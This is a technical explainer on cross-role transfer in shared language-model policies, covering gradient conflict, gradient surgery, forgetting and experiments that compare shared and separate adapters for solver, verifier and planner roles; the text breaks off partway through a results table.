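# Does training a neural network in one role change how it behaves in its other roles?

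## Roles in a single network and how to test whether they affect each other

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and continues it. What it writes depends on the text it receives and on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. With different instructions, the same weights can be used to plan a piece of work, do it or check it. Because all these jobs use the same weights, training the model for one could change how it does the others. Training a model to check answers might make it better or worse at finding them. It might also leave that skill unchanged but make the model terser or harsher in jobs it wasn't trained on.

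Coding assistants are a common example of one network filling several roles. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the main conversation can hand work to "subagents", each with its own instructions and working memory. A user can define one subagent to plan a change and another to review it. By default, these subagents run on the same model as the conversation that started them, so the same weights are used to plan, write and review the change. OpenAI's Codex also uses one model to write and review code, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025). OpenAI trains that model on both tasks.

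### What separates the roles and what they share

A role is a job that a model receives through its prompt. A planner decides which steps to take, and another role carries them out. A solver produces an answer, a critic assesses an answer in words, and a verifier gives a verdict on an answer, usually "correct" or "incorrect".

Roles often differ by only a few sentences in the prompt. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) instructs the planner to write a step-by-step plan but not to give the final answer, and instructs the critic to evaluate the plan and give feedback on it. Both agents have the same general system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) writes a planner as $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid p_{\text{planner}}, \cdot)$ and a worker as $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid p_{\text{worker}},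 \cdot)$, with different prompts $p$ but the same weights $\theta$. A set of trained weights that plays every role in this way is called a shared policy.

Developers can mark the difference between roles more firmly. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) uses a chat template, the fixed layout that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, to give each of four coding agents a system prompt that sets its responsibility, its output format and when it should refuse. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) mark roles even more firmly with a role embedding, a learned vector placed before the input to show which role is active. Their model, built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B, translates planning problems into a formal language as "Actor", scores the translation as "Judge" and repairs it as "Editor". Each role also has its own small output head, but about 95%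 of the parameters are shared by all three.

Adapters separate roles much more cleanly. An adapter is a small set of added weights that are trained while the main network stays frozen. The usual kind, LoRA, adds the product of two narrow matrices to a frozen weight matrix $W$, giving $W + BA$. If $W$ is 2,000 by 2,000, it has 4 million frozen numbers, and a rank-64 adapter adds 256,000 trainable ones. If each role has its own adapter, the roles have separate policies. They still share what the base network learned earlier, but updating one role's adapter does not change the others' adapters.

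### How training reaches a role

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example outputs by raising the probability it gives each token (a word or piece of a word) in them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own outputs and is rewarded for some of them. No human has to score the outputs if a program can check them, for instance by comparing a final number with the known answer.

Many experiments on roles use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model samples a group of outputs to one question, and a scorer gives each a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each output,

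$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

and raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage while lowering that of the rest, with a limit on how far a single update can go. Suppose two of eight answers are right and earn 1, and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the question pushes the model nowhere. GRPO's predecessor, PPO, needs a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. Reinforcement learning calls that network a critic too, but it has nothing to do with the critic role.

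The same procedure trains a verifier when the input is a question with a proposed answer and the reward depends on whether the verifier judges that answer correctly. When both roles share a policy, their updates change the same weights. These updates can point in opposing directions (gradient conflict), so a step that helps one role hurts the other.

### Capability and disposition

Training a model in one role could change its capabilities in another, such as how often it is right, or its dispositions, which are stable tendencies in behaviour like leniency or terseness. Researchers who measure dispositions in AI systems often call them propensities. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) informally describe the contrast as one between what a system can do and what it tends to do.

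Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the contrast a mathematical form. For a capability at level $s$ and a task of difficulty $b$, the chance of success is $\sigma(a(s-b))$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and $a$ sets its steepness. More capability always helps. For a disposition, the chance of success is proportional to

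$$\sigma(a(s-b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u-s)),$$

which forms a hill: success is likely between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$, and falls away on both sides. Their example is a choice between \$10 for certain, \$30 with a 50% chance and \$500 with a 1% chance. The middle option has the highest expected value. A reckless system takes the long shot and an overcautious one takes the \$10, though both may be perfectly able to do the sum.

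A code reviewer's recall is the share of real bugs that it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are real bugs. Trębacz and colleagues could trade one for the other just by changing the reviewer's guidelines, from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible, which is a shift in disposition. GPT-5.1-Codex improved on GPT-5 in both precision and recall, which a change in strictness alone would not do. The right strictness also depends on the use. Trębacz and colleagues tolerate over-sensitive checks when scoring code during training, but want the reviewer that developers see to leave out doubtful remarks.

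Accuracy alone can hide the difference. A verifier that rejects everything has no skill, but it is right 80% of the time on a test where four in five answers are wrong. Evaluations therefore need to report the share of correct answers the verifier accepts separately from the share of wrong answers it rejects. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues address the same problem by writing questions so easy that lack of skill should not cause many failures, so the failures mostly reflect the tendency under study.

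### Cross-role transfer

Cross-role transfer is any change in one role that results from training in another. It is positive if it helps and negative if it harms. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, found both positive and negative transfer in one set of experiments. They used GRPO to train some Qwen2.5 models only to solve mathematics problems and others only to judge their own solutions.

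Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model only as a verifier raised its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 52.2% to 55.2% when it answered by majority vote over its own samples. This is positive transfer from verifier to solver, though the gain is only fifteen problems. Training the 3-billion-parameter model only as a solver lowered its accuracy at judging another model's solutions from 59.8% to 55.2%, which is negative transfer from solver to verifier. This effect varied with model size, as the same solver training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's judging accuracy by 4.4 points.

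Their largest model also shows that two kinds of training can produce similar capability but different dispositions. After verifier training, it solved 38.4% of problems on average across six benchmarks, compared with 38.9% after solver training, but its answers averaged 1,152 tokens instead of 4,458. Because this compares two trained models, part of the gap in length may come from solver training making answers longer. Working out how much each kind of training contributed would require the untrained model's average answer length.

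### Four experimental designs

The most direct experiment is to train one role and test another. Chen and colleagues gave the solver-trained and verifier-trained models 1,000 training steps each, with the same batch size and source of problems. If researchers also test the untrained model, a change in the role they didn't train must come from training the other one, and the direction of the effect is clear. This design doesn't show what happens when both roles train together, because the solver's own updates may add to, cancel or outweigh the effect of training the verifier.

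Comparing a shared policy with separate policies tests whether roles trained together affect each other. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) made 36 training runs across three ways of dividing the work, three sizes of the Qwen3 model, and two domains, mathematics and code. Each run used either one adapter for all roles or one per type of role. Every role trains and receives the same reward in both setups, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of sharing. Because a difference in the final score does not show which role affected which, they also graded each role's output on its own answer.

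This comparison is informative only if both the shared and the separate models learn something. In an ablation by Zhang and colleagues, the shared model solved 71% of the problems in Mystery BlocksWorld, a block-stacking puzzle with disguised names, while three separate 7-billion-parameter models solved none. The Actor without the other roles also solved none, as did the Actor with the Editor, so the training set-up may have failed for some reason other than the models being separate. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much sharing helps when separate models do learn.

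Two roles in one network can affect each other through their shared weights or through the text they exchange. For example, a critic that writes better feedback gives the solver better material to work with, even if the solver's weights don't change. Freezing one role while training the other separates these two effects. The frozen role needs its own copy of the weights or its own adapter, because when roles share all their weights, training one changes the other even if the other receives no reward. Once they are separate, training one role can't change the other's weights, so any gain comes from the trained role adapting to what its partner writes. If the gain is as large as it is with shared weights, sharing wasn't needed to produce it. Developers also freeze roles for practical reasons. Zeng and colleagues cite Kimi K2.5, whose team froze its subagents because joint training was unstable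 and made it unclear which role had earned the reward.

Researchers need a different design to test dispositions. They measure a trait with and without the prompt under which training rewarded it. For example, training might reward a model for mentioning goblins when a prompt asks it to adopt the persona of a playful expert. Researchers then count how often it mentions goblins under that prompt and in its default persona, the assistant that appears when no prompt asks for another. If the mentions increase only under the prompt, the model has learned to tie the habit to the playful persona. If they also increase in the default persona, the habit has spread. Researchers also need both counts from before training, because a prompt can bring out a trait without any training. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, for instance, shifted models' risk aversion and other tendencies by prompting alone.

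### Confounds

Two arms of an experiment seldom get the same training. Zeng and colleagues did not match theirs on generated tokens, trainable parameters or optimizer steps (the individual updates to the weights). In their voting workflow, three solvers answer and an aggregator picks or combines the answers. With separate policies, the solvers' adapter took three optimizer steps for every one by the aggregator's, while a shared adapter took all four. The optimizer also keeps separate running statistics for separate policies. Any of these differences in training, rather than interference between roles, could explain a difference between the arms. Zeng and colleagues trained each configuration once and treated gaps under about two points as ties.

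A change in output format can look like a change in skill. In one of the same team's coding runs, the roles that wrote candidate programs stopped closing their code blocks, and the grader marked the programs wrong. The reward never penalised this because it depended only on the final answer, which came from a role that still closed its block. With the closing mark restored, the candidates scored about 8%, compared with nearly 12% for a solver trained alone, so part of the deficit was real. Length can mislead in a similar way. An answer that reaches the token limit before stating a result counts as wrong, so a model that has merely become briefer may appear to have improved at mathematics. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) even uses format and length as the signal for training mathematical solvers without access to correct answers.

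One role's outputs may also become another's training data. Chen and colleagues built the verifier's exercises from solutions that the model had just written, after discarding malformed and overlong ones and questions on which every attempt had failed. They kept right and wrong solutions equal in number, so that always giving the same verdict would be correct only half the time. But the exercises change as the solver changes, so a verifier trained alongside an improving solver may get better because it sees more instructive mistakes, not because the two roles share weights. If each model judges its own solutions, the test changes too, since a stronger solver's remaining errors may be harder to spot. For part of their evaluation, they therefore had every model judge solutions from the same outside model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The 4.6-point loss in the 3-billion-parameter model was measured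 on that common test.

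## How an update made in one role changes the others

Each training step is meant to lower a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss is high when the model gives the example outputs a low probability. In reinforcement learning, the loss is the negative of the expected reward. Each role has its own loss because it has its own prompts and examples or rewards. When the roles share a policy, a step that lowers one role's loss usually changes the other roles' losses too.

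### The first-order rule

The gradient of a loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Let $g_A$ be the gradient of role A's loss and $g_B$ the gradient of role B's. To improve A, gradient descent moves the weights $\theta$ a short way against $g_A$, to $\theta - \eta g_A$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A Taylor expansion of B's loss gives its value at the new weights:

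$$L_B(\theta - \eta g_A) = L_B(\theta) - \eta\, g_A \cdot g_B + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_A^{\top} H_B\, g_A + \dots$$

The dot product $g_A \cdot g_B$ multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. $H_B$ holds the second derivatives of B's loss, which measure how sharply it curves. If $\eta$ is small enough, the terms after the first two hardly matter, which leaves

$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B.$$

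A step for A therefore helps B when the dot product is positive and harms B when it is negative. The same formula gives the change in A's own loss as $-\eta \lVert g_A \rVert^2$, which is negative unless $g_A$ is zero.

The dot product mixes the direction of the gradients with their size. Cosine similarity isolates the direction by dividing out the lengths:

$$\cos\phi = \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\lVert g_A \rVert\, \lVert g_B \rVert}.$$

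The cosine similarity of two gradients runs from −1, when they point in opposite directions, through 0, when they are at right angles, to 1, when they point in the same direction. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls two gradients conflicting when their cosine similarity is below zero. Researchers can compute it for any two jobs that share weights, such as reasoning and tool use in one language model.

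Suppose a network has only two weights, and the loss gradients for roles A and B are $g_A = (3, 1)$ and $g_B = (-1, 2)$. Their dot product is $-3 + 2 = -1$ and their cosine similarity is about −0.14, so the two roles conflict mildly. With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$, a step on A's loss lowers that loss by $0.1 \times 10 = 1.0$ and raises B's by 0.1. A step on B's loss lowers that loss by 0.5 and raises A's by 0.1. To first order, such harm is always mutual, and equal at the same learning rate, because $g_A \cdot g_B = g_B \cdot g_A$.

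With a separate adapter for each role, the two gradients have no weights in common, so the dot product is exactly zero.

Most developers train language models with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step using running averages of past gradients, so the step $\Delta\theta$ doesn't point directly opposite $g_A$. B's loss still changes by about $g_B \cdot \Delta\theta$, but the sign of $g_A \cdot g_B$ only imperfectly predicts whether that loss rises or falls.

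### Why size matters as well as direction

When two roles train together, the usual method is to add their gradients and take one step on the sum. In the example the sum is $(2, 3)$. The step lowers A's loss by $0.1 \times (6 + 3) = 0.9$ and B's by $0.1 \times (-2 + 6) = 0.4$. Both roles improve even though their gradients conflict, but each improves by 0.1 less than it would have alone.

Now make A's gradient five times as long, as would happen if a developer gave A's loss five times the weight. The sum becomes $(15, 5) + (-1, 2) = (14, 7)$. Its dot product with $g_B$ is $-14 + 14 = 0$, so the step leaves B's loss exactly where it was, to first order. With any larger multiple, B gets worse. The angle between the gradients hasn't changed at all. In general, a step on the sum harms B when the gradients conflict and

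$$\lVert g_A \rVert > \frac{\lVert g_B \rVert}{\lvert \cos\phi \rvert},$$

so a mild conflict needs a large imbalance before it does damage, and a severe one needs little. In language models an imbalance can arise without anyone choosing it, for instance when one role writes much longer outputs and so supplies a larger gradient share.

Curvature can also make a step raise one of the losses. Suppose both losses have a second derivative of 10 in every direction. The step on the unscaled sum $(2, 3)$ then adds $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.01 \times 10 \times 13 = 0.65$ to each loss. A's loss still falls, by 0.25, but B's rises by 0.25 instead of falling by 0.4. Halving the learning rate halves the first-order decrease but quarters the curvature term, so B's loss falls by about 0.04.

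Yu and colleagues accordingly blame the harm on a combination of conditions rather than on conflict alone. In this "tragic triad", the gradients conflict, their lengths are very different, and curvature is high. When all three occur, a step helps the task with the larger gradient less than the gradients predict and hurts the other task more. To look for the triad, they trained one network on two simulated robot tasks, reaching for a point and pressing a button, and tracked the first 100 iterations. Curvature stayed positive and grew. Until the network began to learn the second task, most iterations with conflicting gradients had enough conflict and imbalance to meet their criterion. After that, fewer did. This fits their account, but it is one pair of tasks early in training, and a task that the network hasn't started to learn may have an unusual gradient for other reasons.

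### Gradient surgery

To break the triad, Yu and colleagues proposed removing the conflict before each step. Their algorithm, PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"), works as follows:

1. Compute each task's gradient separately on the current batch.
2. Make a working copy of each gradient and compare it with the other tasks' original gradients, one at a time and in random order. Where the dot product is negative, subtract the part of the copy that points against the other gradient: $g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_j \rVert^2}\, g_j$. Otherwise leave the copy alone.
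3. Add up the working copies and pass the total to the optimizer as if it were an ordinary gradient.

In the unscaled example, A's gradient becomes $(3, 1) + \tfrac{1}{5}(-1, 2) = (2.8, 1.4)$, which is perpendicular to $g_B$. B's gradient becomes $(-1, 2) + \tfrac{1}{10}(3, 1) = (-0.7, 2.1)$, which is perpendicular to $g_A$. Their sum is $(2.1, 3.5)$. A step using this sum lowers A's loss by 0.98 and B's by 0.49, compared with 0.9 and 0.4 for the sum of the original gradients.

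Most of that improvement comes from taking a longer step, since the projected sum is 13% longer than the plain one. Lengthening the plain step to match gives gains of about 1.02 for A and 0.45 for B, almost exactly the same total as with PCGrad, which only moves a little of the gain from A to B. PCGrad makes more difference when A's gradient is five times as long. The projected sum then lowers B's loss by 0.49, while the plain sum leaves it unchanged, and both lower A's loss by the same amount.

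Yu and colleagues also proved a sufficient condition for one PCGrad step to end at a lower total loss than one plain step. The curvature and the step size must be large enough, and the cosine similarity must be at or below $-\Phi$, where

$$\Phi = \frac{2\lVert g_A \rVert \lVert g_B \rVert}{\lVert g_A \rVert^2 + \lVert g_B \rVert^2}$$

is 1 for gradients of equal length and approaches 0 as their lengths diverge. In the example $\Phi$ is 0.94 before scaling and 0.28 after it, so a cosine of −0.14 meets the condition in neither case. A's gradient would have to be about fourteen times as long as B's. The theorem therefore gives its guarantee only where a conflict is severe or one task dominates heavily.

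PCGrad did well in early tests. On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, a single network trained with PCGrad learned all ten tasks in the smaller suite and about 70% of the fifty in the larger one. A network trained in the ordinary way learned fewer than half of the tasks in either suite. Separate networks eventually did as well as PCGrad but needed about 2 million more samples on the ten tasks and 15 million more on the fifty. In an image-classification test with twenty tasks, a single network trained with PCGrad reached 71% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for separate networks.

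### The case for plain summing

Two groups challenged these gains in 2022. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared PCGrad and several rival methods with a plain sum of the losses, on three image benchmarks and the same Meta-World suites. They trained the plain sum with standard single-task techniques, such as early stopping, weight penalties and, for the robot tasks, better reward normalisation. No specialised method consistently beat it. They suspect that the weak baseline in the original Meta-World experiments lacked reward normalisation. PCGrad was also slow, because it needs a separate gradient for every task. With 40 tasks on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, it ran about 35 times slower than the plain sum. On the 50 robot tasks, it took more than a week, while the plain sum took about 15 hours.

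Kurin and colleagues also showed that each PCGrad step is equivalent to multiplying each task's gradient by a factor of at least one and adding the results. In the unscaled example, $(2.1, 3.5)$ is $1.1\,g_A + 1.2\,g_B$. With A's gradient five times as long, the factors are 1.02 for A and 2 for B, so doubling the weight on B's loss would give nearly the same step. With more than two tasks, the factors also depend on the random order of the projections. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) had already reported that PCGrad works well only with a random order, and suggested on that basis that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right.

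If PCGrad only changes the weights on the losses, fixed weights might work as well. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* on translation from English into two languages at once. They trained networks with French making up from 10% to 90% of the examples, and plotted the loss on one language against the loss on the other. The best runs traced a curve, called a Pareto front, along which one language could improve only at the other's expense. In translation into French and Chinese, PCGrad and four other methods all reached the curve but none went beyond it. In most runs, the weights the methods implied barely changed. In translation into French and Romanian, where Romanian had only about 610,000 examples and French had 41 million, a fixed split of about 30 to 70 gave the best test results on both languages,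 while the specialised methods settled near equal weights and did worse.

These replies do not disprove interference. The trade-off curve for French and Chinese exists because training on each language worsens performance on the other, and PCGrad achieved no better trade-off than a well-chosen mixture of examples. Computing separate gradients slowed training from about 12 steps a second to 5. When Xin and colleagues instead used a network four times as deep, which slowed training by the same amount, both languages improved at every mixture.

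They also found a reason to distrust small differences between methods. When they tried learning rates only at tenfold intervals, as many researchers do, changing the learning rate they started from affected the results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed. So a comparison that repeats each run with several seeds but tunes the learning rate coarsely can look much more certain than it is.

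Xin and colleagues' largest network had 187 million parameters and learned from example translations. Their results may not carry over to roles in a pretrained language model with billions of parameters, especially under reinforcement learning, where the gradients are noisier and the examples change as the model does. Kurin and colleagues also leave open the possibility that plain summing fails in settings they didn't try. Still, any test of gradient surgery on roles should include a comparison with tuned fixed weights, which for roles means varying how many planning, solving or checking examples go into each batch.

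### Negative transfer before language models

The rule describes one step, but training takes many thousands. Researchers in multi-task learning, which trains one network for several tasks, have long measured the result at the end of training. Standley, Zamir and colleagues ran one of the most systematic experiments in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (2019). They chose five vision tasks: labelling the objects in an image, estimating depth, estimating the direction each surface faces, finding keypoints and finding edges. They trained a separate network for each of the 31 possible combinations, on about 4 million images of building interiors. For each pair, they compared a shared network with two networks of half the size, so that both options needed the same amount of computation.

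Training tasks in pairs made performance 1.15% worse on average in a small network of about 4 million parameters, and 13.54% better in a larger one of 16.5 million. Three gains of 61% to 89% account for most of the larger network's average improvement, and its other seventeen effects average about 3%. The number of harmful effects barely changed, from nine of twenty in the small network to eight of twenty in the large one.

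They were also not the same eight. The correlation between the effects in the small and large networks was only 0.08. Training edge detection alongside object labelling made edge detection 35% worse in the small network and 28% better in the large one. When the large network was trained on a twentieth of the images, edge detection was 22% worse. A result about which jobs train well together in one network may therefore not carry over to a network of another size. However, Standley and colleagues did not search over learning rates, and the later finding about coarse tuning suggests that some of this instability could come from the training settings.

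The first-order rule is symmetric, but the final effects they measured were not. Learning to estimate surface direction improved the task trained alongside it in 15 of 16 networks, while accuracy at estimating surface direction tended to suffer. Lasting transfer can therefore run mainly one way, even though the help or harm from a single step is mutual. They also compared their pairings with an earlier study of transfer learning, where a network is trained on one task and then adapted to another. The pairs that did well in sequence differed from those that did well when trained together. For the same reason, training a model as a solver and then testing it as a verifier may be a poor guide to what happens when both roles train at once.

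In PPO, a reinforcement learning method, developers often let the policy, which picks actions, share most of its weights with the value function, which estimates reward. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) studied this choice on Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games. Sharing was important because features that the value function learned from the screen also helped the policy, but the two objectives interfered with each other. The paper's method alternates between two phases. In the first, the policy trains without any gradient from the value function. In the second, which comes after every 32 policy updates, the policy's network also learns to predict value, with a penalty for changing its choice of actions. This method learned faster than a well-tuned PPO in nearly every game.

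One variant used a single network, blocking the value function's gradient from the shared layers during the policy phase and letting it through in the second phase. It did almost as well as two full networks, which shows that the weights themselves need not be separate. Performance suffered when the second phase came too often, as one would expect if each such phase disturbs the policy. Splitting the phases also let Cobbe and colleagues reuse data at different rates for the policy and the value function, so the comparison with PPO doesn't measure interference alone. One pass over each batch was about right for the policy, while the value function benefited from around six. A conventional shared network must use the same number for both.

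Later work emphasized such mismatches more. *DNA* (2022) measured the noise in the two gradients and found that the policy's was much noisier, which implies that the policy should learn from much larger batches than the value function. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists, among the drawbacks of sharing a network, gradients that differ in scale and direction and having to use the same batch size and number of passes for both objectives. GRPO avoids the pairing of policy and value function, but two roles in a language model can still be mismatched in the same way, for example if a verifier's one-word verdicts give a steadier signal than a solver's long solutions. Training both roles at the same rate on equal batches could then hold one back even if their gradients don't conflict in direction.

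Among the older experiments, the closest to a shared policy with several roles comes from games with many agents. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021) built a game in which each agent has a colour that it can't see and must move to the landmark of that colour. They compared a separate network for each agent, one network for all agents, and one network for all agents that also receives the agent's number. Separate networks can learn the game easily, but a shared network without the numbers can't, because it can't tell the agents apart. The shared network with the numbers has all the information it needs, yet its performance dropped sharply with as few as three colours. Enlarging the network in proportion to the number of colours, from a base of about 18,000 parameters, didn't fix this.

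That result is a reason for caution about shared policies, and it is evidence against the idea that more capacity always cures interference. Christianos and colleagues responded by grouping the agents before training. They trained a small model to predict each agent's next observation and reward, used it to cluster similar agents, and gave each cluster one shared network. This kept the speed of sharing among similar agents and allowed higher returns than using one network for all agents or a separate network for each.

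The agent's number, though, gives a network trained from scratch no information about what to do, so the network has to learn what each number means through reward. In *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (2026), several policies also share one network, but each receives a description of its own target, such as the position of a feeding request and the time left to meet it. All of the policies do the same kind of job, so what the network learns for one target applies to the others. A language model's role prompt is more like such a description than like a bare number, and the model could already read it before the role training began. Planning, solving and checking may still differ more from each other than moving to one target differs from moving to another.

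### Parameter overlap and network width

One explanation for the effect of size is that a larger network has room to keep different skills in different weights. Seo, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training*, looked for this separation in networks that predict where pedestrians will go and plan a robot's path through the crowd. Starting from a network trained on both tasks, the researchers fine-tuned one copy on each task and marked the half of the weights that had changed most in each copy. The weights marked in both copies, as a share of those marked in at least one, made up 41–42% in networks with a width of 32 to 128 units and 34–35% at widths of 256 and 512.

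The drop is more substantial when compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two halves picked at random would share a quarter of all the weights and cover three quarters between them, an overlap of one third. The wide networks were therefore close to the overlap expected for two unrelated jobs, while the narrow ones reused the same weights noticeably more. In a second measurement, the overlap fell from 42.6% in a network of 0.87 million parameters to 36.9% in one of 7.04 million. Seo and colleagues call that a mild decline and conclude that size alone won't resolve the conflict, but the excess over chance fell by more than half.

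Overlap alone doesn't show harm, so the researchers also tested its effect directly. They trained the two copies on separate sets of weights, then on sets with a growing overlap, and merged each pair into one network. As the overlap rose from 0 to 30%, the average error in the planned path rose by 14% and the error in the predicted paths by 10%. Most of the increase in planning error came with the first 5% of overlap. This is good evidence that overlap can cause interference in a small network merged from two copies. It is weaker evidence about roles that train together, because joint training can adjust a shared weight to suit both roles, while merging adds two changes that were made separately.

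Shared weights can also help. Seo and colleagues tried three ways of splitting prediction into two smaller jobs, and the split with the most overlap between the two jobs gave the best predictions. Under the first-order rule, shared weights can help or harm, because overlap counts the weights that both jobs change, while the sign of the dot product depends on whether the jobs change them in the same direction.

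Their recent experiments also included PCGrad, which cut the planning error from 0.93 under ordinary joint training to 0.40, but the prediction error rose slightly, from 0.66 to 0.67. Training on separate weights and then merging them gave a planning error of 0.40 and a prediction error of 0.60. A further round of joint training on the unused weights reduced these to 0.36 and 0.51. The comparison doesn't resolve the criticisms from 2022 because it has no sweep of fixed loss weights. It suggests, though, that separate training followed by joint training can work better than either one alone, much as the alternating phases did for policy and value.

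All these networks are tiny next to a language model. Seo and colleagues expect less of a problem in language models, and cite earlier work in which the largest 10%, or even 1%, of the changes from fine-tuning a large model were enough to keep its performance on a task. Such spare capacity would make it easier for roles to coexist, but training might not use it.

### Forgetting

A model can also get worse at one job simply because it has trained for a long time on another. This is ordinary forgetting, and it differs from gradient conflict in what it takes to produce it and what it takes to stop it. When roles A and B train together, every step includes B's own gradient, which pulls B's loss back down. When only A trains, nothing does. Over many steps B's loss changes by roughly

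$$-\eta \sum_t g_A(\theta_t) \cdot g_B(\theta_t),$$

plus the curvature terms, and no part of this sum corrects an error in B.

Training on A can cause a model to forget B even when the two don't conflict at the start. A model that already does B well may be near a minimum of B's loss, where $g_B$ is almost zero and the first-order rule predicts almost no change. Training on A then moves the weights away from that minimum. Near it, B's loss rises with the square of the distance, so moving twice as far raises the loss about four times as much. The distance depends heavily on how the developer sets up the training, including the learning rate.

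*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) shows that training settings can affect how much of its older skills a language model keeps when it learns a new one. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on examples of tool use and tested it on older skills that included coding, general knowledge and following instructions. Of two settings with nearly the same gain in tool use, the one with the lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 percentage points lower on tool use but kept 9.27 points more of the older skills. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so the difference in tool use amounts to one question, averaged over three runs. A developer who chose between the two settings by tool-use score alone would have picked the one that kept less of the older skills.

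The same study weakens the explanation, proposed by several researchers, that supervised fine-tuning causes forgetting because it trains a model on text from elsewhere, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on its own outputs. Joshi and colleagues revisited a case in which Llama-3.1-8B had forgotten a good deal under supervised fine-tuning and little under GRPO. With different settings, supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO's gain on the new task with essentially no loss of older skills. They also tested a method that trains the model on its own outputs, and found that it too could cause substantial forgetting if they chose its settings by the new task alone. That method tolerated a wider range of settings, so the source of the text may still make some difference.

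Capacity also affects how much a network forgets when it is updated. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained two networks of 6 million parameters on English text, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, and then fine-tuned both on Spanish. The first could learn Spanish and keep its English if it was penalized for changing its old predictions. The second had little spare capacity and lost some English with every improvement in Spanish. Among networks with equal loss before fine-tuning, larger ones forgot less.

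The most effective remedy in their experiments was to keep the old material in the training. They had a model write text before fine-tuning, then penalised it during fine-tuning for changing its predictions on that text. This nearly eliminated forgetting when Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct learned Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and in smaller models it made high learning rates safe to use. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains an adapter, was not a substitute. In a 205-million-parameter model, it learned less of the new material than full fine-tuning and forgot more of the old. Although the original weights stayed the same, the adapter changed the model's behaviour when switched on, and a single adapter shared by several roles is always on.

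When training in one role makes a model worse in another, the cause could be forgetting rather than a conflict between the roles. Forgetting may explain why Chen and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model got worse at checking, since its solver training included no checking exercises. Repeating the training with a lower learning rate, or with a small share of checking exercises in each batch, would help distinguish the two explanations. If checking no longer got worse and the model still learned to solve as well as before, forgetting would be the likelier cause. If checking still got worse, or could recover only if solving got worse, the roles would conflict or the model would have too little capacity for both.

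## One shared policy or several: solvers and evaluators trained together

When all the roles train at once, each keeps supplying its own gradient, so ordinary forgetting matters less. Training one role could still make another worse through the weights they share. Zeng and colleagues tested this in their 36 training runs with shared or separate adapters, and separate adapters usually did better. But much of the difference seems to come from how the training loss weights short outputs against long ones, which developers can change without separating the roles.

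### Three workflows and one reward

In the first workflow, the solver is a generator, and an evaluator returns a verdict and a critique of its answer. If the verdict is anything other than "correct", the generator tries again, with up to three attempts in mathematics and two in code. The second is the voting workflow, which has three solvers, called voters, and an aggregator. In the third workflow, an orchestrator writes a plan, three workers each write a candidate solution, and a synthesizer writes the final answer.

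Every role receives the same reward, which is 1 if the workflow's final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The workflow runs eight times on each problem, and GRPO compares each output only with others from the same role on the same problem. The reward doesn't measure each role's contribution, so a voter that answers wrongly still receives 1 if the final answer is right. In mathematics, about a quarter of the voters' rewarded outputs were wrong, as were over a third of the workers'.

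For comparison, Zeng and colleagues trained a single agent, one adapter that saw only the generator's prompt and was rewarded for its own answer. They tested it both by having it give a single response and by using it in every role of a workflow, although it had never trained as part of a team. The second comparison is fairer because a workflow calls the model several times for each problem.

### Results of the comparison

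The table shows accuracy on 1,412 mathematics problems, in percent, at each run's best checkpoint in its first 300 steps.

| Workflow | Model size | Untrained | Shared policy | Separate policies | Single agent in every role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator and evaluator | 0.6B | 11.3 | 29.5 | 39.5 | 32.8 |
| Generator and evaluator | 1.7B | 28.7 | 50.5 | 57.6 | 48.4 |
| Generator and evaluator | 4B | 48.2 | 65.8 | 75.2 | 71.9 |
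| Voting | 0.6B | 11.7 | 28.3 | 28.5 | 32.1 |
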